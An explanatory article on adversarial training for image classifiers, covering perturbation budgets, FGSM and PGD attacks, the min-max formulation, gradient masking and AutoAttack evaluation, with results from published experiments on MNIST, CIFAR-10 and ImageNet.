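# Adversarial training: generated attacks and minimax games as ways to make supervised and semi-supervised models robust

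## What is an adversarial example, and why train on one?

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model to give the right answer even when somebody has tampered slightly with its input. During training, a program searches around each example for a small change that makes the model fail, and the model then learns from the changed example, either alongside the original or in place of it. Researchers have developed and tested the method mostly on image classifiers.

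### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and picks one label from a fixed list. A computer represents a photograph as a long row of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The classifier turns that row into one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. A linear classifier computes each score in a single step, by multiplying every input number by a weight and adding up the products. A deep neural network stacks many such steps, with simple non-linear functions in between. The weights are the model's parameters, usually written θ.

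During training, the loss ℓ(x, y; θ) measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which lists how fast the loss would change as each parameter increased. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

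The same calculus works on the input. With the weights held fixed, backpropagation, the algorithm that trains the network, can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value with little computation. The sign of each entry shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel value raises the loss. Of the two best-known attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows these signs in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) follows them in many small steps.

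In supervised learning, every training example comes with its correct label. In semi-supervised learning, only some do, and the rest are usually much cheaper to collect because nobody has to label them. The loss above depends on the label y, so it can't be computed for an unlabeled example, and the attacker used in training needs something else to maximize.

### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration needs a definite limit, because without one an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of the field, includes this limit in its definition by requiring the alteration to respect stated constraints on its size and kind. A threat model specifies what an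 attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows.

For images, the limit is usually a number ε, called the perturbation budget. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the attacker may use any δ whose size is at most ε. Size is usually measured with either the l-infinity norm or the l2 norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, so an l-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value by up to ε. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 budget lets the attacker make larger changes to a few values or smaller changes to many.

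Most experiments use a few public image collections. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has 600 pictures of the same size in each of 100 classes. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over a million training photographs, at far higher resolution.

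A CIFAR picture has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs usually divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows each value to rise or fall by up to eight steps on the original scale, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

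*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted this budget for the CIFAR sections of its public leaderboard of robust classifiers. It set 4/255 for ImageNet, and 0.5 for the l2 norm on CIFAR. An l2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR picture changes each value by only about 2.3 steps, though the attacker can concentrate it on fewer values.

These numbers are conventions, and they have been criticized. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors pick out the images that AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, produces at that budget. This objection matters if the attacker must evade a detector, but less so if the budget is only a common yardstick. Croce and colleagues themselves regard robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

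A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its training data were pictures of animals, and can train a substitute model on similar pictures and attack that. Researchers mostly test against white-box attackers because they think a defence should hold in the worst case.

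Testers then summarise a model with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so it is impractical for large models. Testers instead run attacks to find an upper bound. If the model misclassifies 40 of 100 pictures under attack, its robust accuracy on those pictures is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound.

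### From spam filters to deep networks

Email spammers were the first to deliberately tamper with the inputs to learned classifiers. According to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), they had already learned to add innocent words to their messages and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how well adding innocent words worked on Hotmail messages from 2004. They tested two linear filters, which gave each word a weight and blocked a message when the weights summed to more than a threshold.

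A spammer could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding 150 words or fewer, if the words were common in ordinary English text and rare in spam. A spammer who could send test messages and see which got through needed only 30 words. Adding words drawn at random from a dictionary made the messages look more like spam.

Non-linear models can be evaded too, though for some years researchers hoped they would hold up better. Biggio and Roli quote a team that in 2013 got only 0.025% of its malicious files past a non-linear detector and credited the non-linearity. So few got through because the attack was suited to linear models. The same year, Biggio, Roli and their co-workers evaded non-linear models, including neural networks, with little trouble by following the classifier's gradient.

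Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reached the same finding from a different question in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples". They wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a given wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team expected the background or the object's shape to change visibly. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, and the changes were almost invisible. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although the average distortion was only about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or under two steps out of 255.

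Two other findings from that paper shaped later research. First, random noise did far less damage than targeted changes. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still left 51% accuracy, while targeted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Second, inputs altered to fool one model could also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit collection and altered digits to fool one of them. These digits raised the other network's error rate only from 2.1% to 5.9%, but when the researchers enlarged the changes somewhat, it rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

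The weakness persists in newer models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled current commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with attacks they computed on public models using techniques about a decade old.

### Why many small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear classifier. Suppose one tells ships from trucks in CIFAR-sized pictures. It has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. The score is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the classifier answers "ship" if the score is above zero and "truck" if it is below. Suppose a picture of a ship scores +0.5.

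Changing a single value by 8/255 moves the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, which is nothing. But the attacker may change all of them. She lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change now pushes the score down by the same 0.0003 and nothing cancels (leaving aside values already at black or white):

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The score drops from +0.5 to −0.46 and the predicted label changes from ship to truck, though no input value has changed by more than 3% of its range.

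Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. Every value still moves by 8/255, but about half of the changes push the score up and half push it down. A sum of n independent steps of equal size and random sign typically has the size of √n steps, and √3,072 is about 55:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The score stays close to 0.5 and the answer does not change. A shift of 0.96 would be a 55-standard-deviation event. For coin tossing to produce it routinely, every value would have to move by about 1.7 on a scale that only runs from 0 to 1.

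So the attacker's effect grows with the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows only with its square root. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, the ratio is about 390. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give a general formula for the attacker's effect on the score, which is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. They also attacked a real linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of altered ones. The budget was much larger, at 0.25, but the digits were still readable because they are nearly pure black and white.

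Goodfellow and colleagues thought this reasoning carried over to deep networks, and argued that they are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this argument and found evidence against it. The path from a picture to its altered version crossed many linear pieces of the network, and tended to cross more of them than a path in a random direction did. The example above is therefore safer as an account of how small changes can add up than as an explanation of why deep networks are vulnerable.

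Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to flip a label, where d is the number of input dimensions. Their proof requires only that the boundary between the classes curve little near the input, so the model need not be linear, and the estimate matched their measurements on deep networks. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions can still fool a linear classifier with a change about ten times as long as the minimum, which may remain invisible on a large picture.

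### Training on the worst case

If a model fails on such inputs, an obvious remedy is to add them to the training data with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues already did this, at first to improve ordinary accuracy. They mixed the original digits with a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced part of the pool as the network changed. The test error of a small network fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% when they used only a standard penalty on large weights. Their search for adversarial examples was slow, which limited how far they could take the idea.

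The modern formulation, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, set it out, nests one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ of size at most ε ]

The inner maximisation holds the model fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed inputs. Then the search starts again, because a change that caused an error with the old weights may not cause one with the new weights. The label y stays the same throughout, on the assumption that the allowed changes are too small to make a ship really look like a truck.

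Adding random noise to the training pictures takes far less computation, but it is a poor substitute because it exposes the model to almost nothing of what an attacker could do. In the linear example, noise within the budget hardly changes the score, and about half the time the change makes the picture easier to classify.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the comparison on handwritten digits, again with a budget of 0.25. A network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training with random noise of the same maximum size made almost no difference, with an error of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Training a somewhat larger network on adversarial examples reduced the error to 17.9%. That result overstates the method's benefit, since the test used the same one-step attack as the training. The network was also confident in its remaining wrong answers, with an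 average confidence of 81.4%.

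## How does a model generate attacks on itself during training?

The attacks in adversarial training come from the model under training, because the program computes them from the model's own gradients. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the nested optimisation from the previous section in the form that most later work has kept:

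min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

E is the expected value over the data distribution, which the program estimates by averaging over training examples. S is the set of changes δ within the budget. Zhao and colleagues also require every value of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid picture.

When the loss is cross-entropy, a value below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that the model gives the correct label more than half of the probability and so answers correctly. If the inner maximum, the largest loss over S, is below 0.69 for a picture, no allowed change can make the model get that picture wrong. In practice, though, an attack may not find the largest loss, so a loss below 0.69 under attack doesn't guarantee that the model is right for every allowed change.

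Min-max formulas are older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose first paper on the subject dates from 1939. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* credits Huang and colleagues with the first min-max formulation of adversarial training, in 2015. Huang's team already thought that the key was to find strong adversarial examples.

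### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A deep network's loss rises and falls irregularly as the input changes, which makes its exact maximum hard to find. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with a straight-line approximation around the original input. If g₁, g₂, … are the entries of the gradient with respect to the input, then for small changes

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

This sum is easy to maximise, because each change appears in its own term and has its own limit of ε. Where g is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where g is negative, it is −ε. Written for all values at once, the attack is

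δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; θ))

where ∇ₓ denotes the gradient with respect to x. This is FGSM. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

For an input with three values and gradient entries of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, the best changes with ε = 0.03 are +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × 2.6 = 0.078. The third value moves as far as the first, though it has only a twentieth of the effect, because ε limits each value separately.

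Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on the average of two losses, one on the clean input and one on its FGSM version. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, this reduced the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network also resisted most digits altered to fool the original network, misclassifying 19.6% of them. The original network misclassified 40.9% of the digits altered to fool the adversarially trained one.

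The network needed 1,600 units per layer, up from 240 in an earlier version. At that size, it misclassified 1.14% of clean digits after ordinary training and an average of 0.78% over five runs after adversarial training, so the attacks improved ordinary accuracy too. That result hasn't carried over well, and the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* attributes a similar gain in its own experiment to a peculiarity of MNIST.

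### Where one step is exact

For a linear classifier with two labels, the straight-line approximation leads to the true worst case. Logistic regression is the usual example. It turns the score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b a constant, into a probability. With labels of +1 and −1, define the margin as

m = y(w·x + b)

A positive margin means a correct answer, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin grows. The attacker therefore wants the margin as small as possible. Changing the input by δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and the lowest value this can take within the budget is −ε‖w‖₁. Here ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. The worst-case loss is then exactly

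log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

The attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ whatever the picture shows. (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with the label multiplying the penalty as well, which gives the wrong sign when y is −1.)

For the ship-and-truck classifier from the previous section, the l1 norm is 30.72. The formula gives the same fall in margin as before, from 0.5 to −0.46, and the loss roughly doubles, from 0.47 to 0.95. A program can train the model against the perfect attacker by minimising this formula, without searching for attacks.

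The formula resembles ordinary weight regularisation, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small, but the adversarial penalty sits inside the logarithm, next to the margin. An ordinary penalty pushes the weights towards zero with the same force λ throughout training, whereas the force of the adversarial penalty is ε times the probability that the model gives to the wrong label under attack. This probability is 61% at a worst-case margin of −0.46 but only 0.7% at a margin of +5. Once the model classifies an example safely even under attack, the penalty on that example therefore has almost no effect on the weights.

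Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well for deep networks on MNIST, while an l1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even with a coefficient of 0.0025, leaving training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but gave no benefit. They argue that an l1 penalty overestimates what an attacker can do to a network with several layers and several labels, since no single perturbation δ can line up with all the weight vectors at once. Adversarial training can also worsen underfitting. If the model can't fit the clean data well, its margins stay small, so the penalty that adversarial training adds never fades and the fit gets worse.

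### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

A deep network's loss is only roughly linear, and only close to the original input. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, training with FGSM fails. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network this way, and it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-altered test pictures, 90.3% of clean ones and 0.0% of those altered by PGD. They explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, which the network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to other changes. With smaller budgets the linear approximation is better, and FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on.

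PGD recomputes the gradient after every small move. Training with it runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training examples with their labels.
2. For each input x, draw a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and +ε.
3. Keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ, and add α · sign(gradient) to δ. The number α is the step size.
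4. Project the result back into the allowed set: cut any entry of δ above +ε back to +ε and any entry below −ε back to −ε, then do the same for pixel values that have left the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the final x + δ, average it over the batch, and move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
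7. Discard the altered inputs and go on to the next batch.

Cevher (2023) points out in *Mathematics of Data* that "descent" is a misnomer, because the attack increases the loss. The name makes sense only if we think of the attack as descending the negative of the loss.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, settings that are now typical for CIFAR-10. The pixel value of 120 from the earlier example has limits of 112 and 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient stays positive, it climbs to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection sets it to 128. If changes elsewhere in the picture later reverse the sign of its gradient, it starts to fall. Ten steps cover a distance of 20, more than the full width of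 16, so every value can reach either limit from any start.

According to the tutorial chapter, a network trained on attacks that always start from the same point can end up with a loss surface that is nearly flat at that point and steep a short distance away, which makes the attack's first gradient useless. The random start prevents this. The chapter also notes that many people mix some clean examples into the training, which slightly improves ordinary accuracy.

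In a small demonstration on MNIST with an attack budget of 0.1, an ordinary network misclassified 1.1% of clean test digits and 71% under a 20-step attack. A second network of the same design, trained on such attacks, misclassified 17% under attack after one pass through the data and 2.8% after ten. Doubling the attack steps at test time raised the final error rate only to 2.9%.

Generating attacks during training takes extra computation. An ordinary update requires one gradient computation, and a ten-step attack adds ten more. Each of these takes somewhat less work, because the program needs the gradient only for the input, not for the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues measure the work in forward passes, which are single runs of the network from input to output. An ordinary update takes the equivalent of about three, one to compute the loss and two to compute the gradient. Each attack step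 takes about two, so an update with a ten-step attack takes about 23, between seven and eight times the usual amount. Their own training takes 27, or nine times the usual amount, because it uses TRADES, a loss that also compares the model's outputs on the clean and altered pictures. Bai and colleagues cite an estimate that methods of this kind take 3 to 30 times the usual training time.

### Differentiating through a maximum

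Step 6 treats the altered input as fixed, although the attack would have found a different δ if the weights were slightly different. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that FGSM training ignores this dependence because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere. They also tried differentiable attacks, such as small rotations of the input, so that the update could account for the dependence, but these helped the model less.

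Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which ignoring the reaction is harmless. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one example and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed δ. Suppose that the set of allowed changes is closed and bounded, that g has a gradient in θ which varies continuously, and that a single change δ* attains the maximum. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

In words, one finds the worst change, holds it fixed and differentiates as usual.

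A one-dimensional example shows why. Let g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −10 and 10. At θ = 3, the attacker's best choice is δ = 3, which gives a loss of 4.5. If θ rises to 3.1 and δ stays at 3, the loss becomes 4.8. Readjusting to δ = 3.1 adds only 0.005, so almost all of the increase comes from the change in θ. The readjustment adds so little because δ was already at its best value, where small changes barely affect the loss. As the step in θ shrinks, the readjustment's effect shrinks much faster than the step, so it contributes nothing to the slope of the loss with respect to θ.

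Deep networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways, the least troubling of which is that the loss isn't smooth everywhere. Most networks contain units called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These put kinks in the loss, where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training will practically never land exactly on one.

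A more serious problem is that PGD doesn't find the exact maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply, and relies instead on good results in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a simple example of how this can stall training. Inputs range from −1 to 1, and at the starting parameter, the loss is the square of the input when the input is positive and zero when it is negative, so the maximum is at 1. If the attack stops on the flat negative side, the gradient for the parameter is zero and training can't update it.

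Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it. Applied to that region, the theorem shows that the update makes progress against the attack PGD found. This is weaker than showing progress against the worst attack, so the quality of the attack matters a great deal. The tutorial chapter reports that, in practice, the better the inner search, the more closely training behaves as the theorem predicts.

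The remaining condition is that only one change maximises the loss, and the original paper made a mistake about this. Its corollary stated that moving against any nonzero gradient taken at a maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. Cevher, one of the co-authors, uses a very short one in his lectures. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that its maximum is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update moves θ below zero and |θ| increases. The faulty proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at θ = 0 in this example it rises in both directions.

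Latorre and colleagues also built a corrected method, which uses many maximisers to find a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster than PGD training early on for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values). PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why. Cevher tells his students that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice. The theorem is best treated as a reason to try the procedure, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

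### The experiments of 2017

Mądry and colleagues first tested whether the inner search reliably finds strong attacks. If PGD often got stuck at poor local maxima, the model would train on weak attacks and a luckier attacker could still break it. They ran PGD on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 test pictures, starting from 100,000 random points within the budget for each picture. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, yet for any one picture the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This held for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, whose losses were much lower.

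From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, so a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledge that a much higher maximum could exist in some small region that gradient steps rarely reach. All 100,000 runs also used the same method, so they could all miss the same maxima. Still, the finding justifies using only one random start per picture in each pass through the training data, because the next pass will bring a new one.

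An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training points, while a robust one has to separate the boxes around them, which can require a far more intricate boundary and therefore a larger network. On MNIST, small networks trained on PGD attacks gave every digit the same label, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. Larger networks trained on PGD attacks did learn to tell the digits apart. With a budget of 0.3, the final network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 restarts.

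MNIST was a special case, though. The network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these cut off pixel values below some threshold. This removes small changes to dark pixels, and it works because the digits are nearly pure black and white. But when the researchers built such filters in by hand, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test picture.

CIFAR-10 has no such easy way out. There they trained against seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, using a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. These are the accuracies on all 10,000 test pictures:

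| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Only PGD training gave real protection against PGD. The extra width helped mostly on clean images, raising the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but it added only 2.1 points under the 20-step attack. The wide network also did worse against 20 steps than against the seven it had trained on, so the longer search still found attacks that the shorter one missed. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory".

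Under AutoAttack, a tougher test, RobustBench now lists the model from Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy, less than two points below the earlier figure of 45.8%. Its listed clean accuracy, 87.14%, differs slightly from the published one, so the two tests may not have used exactly the same weights. A standard model on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top entry, from Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches a robust accuracy of 73.71% with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. It still uses PGD for its inner loop, with ten steps where Mądry and colleagues used seven.

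## How can one tell whether a trained model is really robust?

When an attack fails on a picture, the failure doesn't show whether the model withstands every allowed change or the attack missed one that fools it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that none exists. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, however many of them fail.

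Attacks can miss adversarial examples for trivial reasons. Suppose a classifier with two labels gives the correct one a score of 2 and the other a score of 0. The wrong label then has a probability of 12%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves all predictions unchanged, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the wrong label falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient with respect to every pixel is then zero, so PGD has no direction to move in.

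Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients stop being useful to an attacker, although harmful changes to the input still exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Their version of PGD, run on the cross-entropy loss, lowered the network's accuracy only to 79.7%, while other attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

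### What one-step training taught the models

An early sign of trouble came from an ImageNet classifier that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained on FGSM attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. It correctly classified 88.7% of pictures altered by FGSM with a budget of 8/255, but only 76.6% of clean ones.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" uses the term label leaking for cases where an adversarially trained model is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to decide which way to move each pixel value, and a single step is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise the label from the change. When the model was trained and tested with a one-step attack that moves towards the label to which the model gives the lowest probability, without using the correct label, accuracy under attack was 73.4%, below the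 clean accuracy of 77.3%.

Leaked labels may not fully explain this effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports it even with attacks that never used the correct label, and attributes it to one-step training itself, after which a step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports a similar problem on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 12/255 and 16/255. The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues also did better on FGSM images than on clean ones.

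Training on attacks computed without the correct label didn't make the ImageNet model robust either. At a budget of 16/255, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under its multi-step version. Kurakin and colleagues thought the model had some indirect protection, because multi-step attacks computed on one model seldom fooled another. An attacker without access to the model would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the model seemed to withstand.

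*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that an adversarially trained model can resist one-step attacks computed on the model itself and still be vulnerable to other attacks. Those one-step attacks gave an error rate of 26.6%, but one-step attacks computed on an undefended network and then transferred to the model gave 36.3%. This order would be strange for a truly robust model, because an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient raised the error rate to 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for an attack with two gradient steps. For the first step, then, the gradient at the original picture was a worse guide than a random direction.

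Their explanation is that one-step training can reach a low loss in two ways. The model can become robust, or its loss can become so sharply curved around the training pictures that a single gradient step finds only weak changes. On an undefended network, the one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach. After one-step training, it achieved only 7%. (The same failure can also set in suddenly during training, which is a problem for attempts to make the attacks cheaper.)

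Ensemble adversarial training generates some of the training attacks using other, fixed networks, whose gradients the model can't influence. For the larger of two ImageNet networks, this reduced the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, while the error rate on clean images rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%. The network came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the models. But the method brought almost no improvement against white-box multi-step attacks.

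### Seven of nine defences

By 2018 most designers of defences were testing against multi-step attacks, but many still overestimated how robust their defences were. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on a design that made gradients useless to attackers. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

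One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The row changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards unchanged but replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It reduced the defence's accuracy from a claimed 50% to 0%. A version of the defence combined with adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone, because its designers had trained it against a weaker attack.

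Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0% by averaging the gradient over random draws, although its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". A third group of defences first ran the picture through a long computation meant to clean it up, which made the gradient vanish or explode during backpropagation. BPDA worked here too, and reduced the accuracy of one such defence from 46% to 9%.

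The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The other was the cascade method mentioned above, whose reported robustness was much lower, about 15% accuracy at half the usual budget.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masked gradients. One-step attacks may beat multi-step ones, black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, and random sampling may find adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. A larger perturbation budget may not make attacks more successful, and attacks may fail on some pictures even when the perturbation is unlimited. A tester can check for all of these symptoms with little compute, but a model that shows none of them may still have masked gradients.

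### Four attacks in one test

Adaptive attacks are designed around the workings of a particular defence, so an expert has to spend time on each new model. To make a test that anyone could run without tuning, Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack.

The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points during 100 iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

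The second attack uses the same search with a different loss. In its basic form, this loss is

−(score of the correct label − highest score of a wrong label) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss stays the same and the masking from the opening example no longer works. AutoAttack runs a variant aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn.

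The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

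Results for four published CIFAR-10 defences show why testing a model with one attack isn't enough. One defence replaces the usual cross-entropy loss in training, one keeps only the largest values in each layer (k-winners-take-all), one penalises the model's gradients (Jacobian regularisation), and one alters labels as well as images (bilateral adversarial training).

| Defence | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
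|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced loss | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Bilateral training | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |

PGD on cross-entropy rarely succeeds against the first model, but two of the other attacks succeed on every image. FAB never succeeds against the second model, on which Square Attack is the most effective. The three gradient-based attacks give similar results on the network of Mądry and colleagues, leaving its accuracy between 44.3% and 44.8%.

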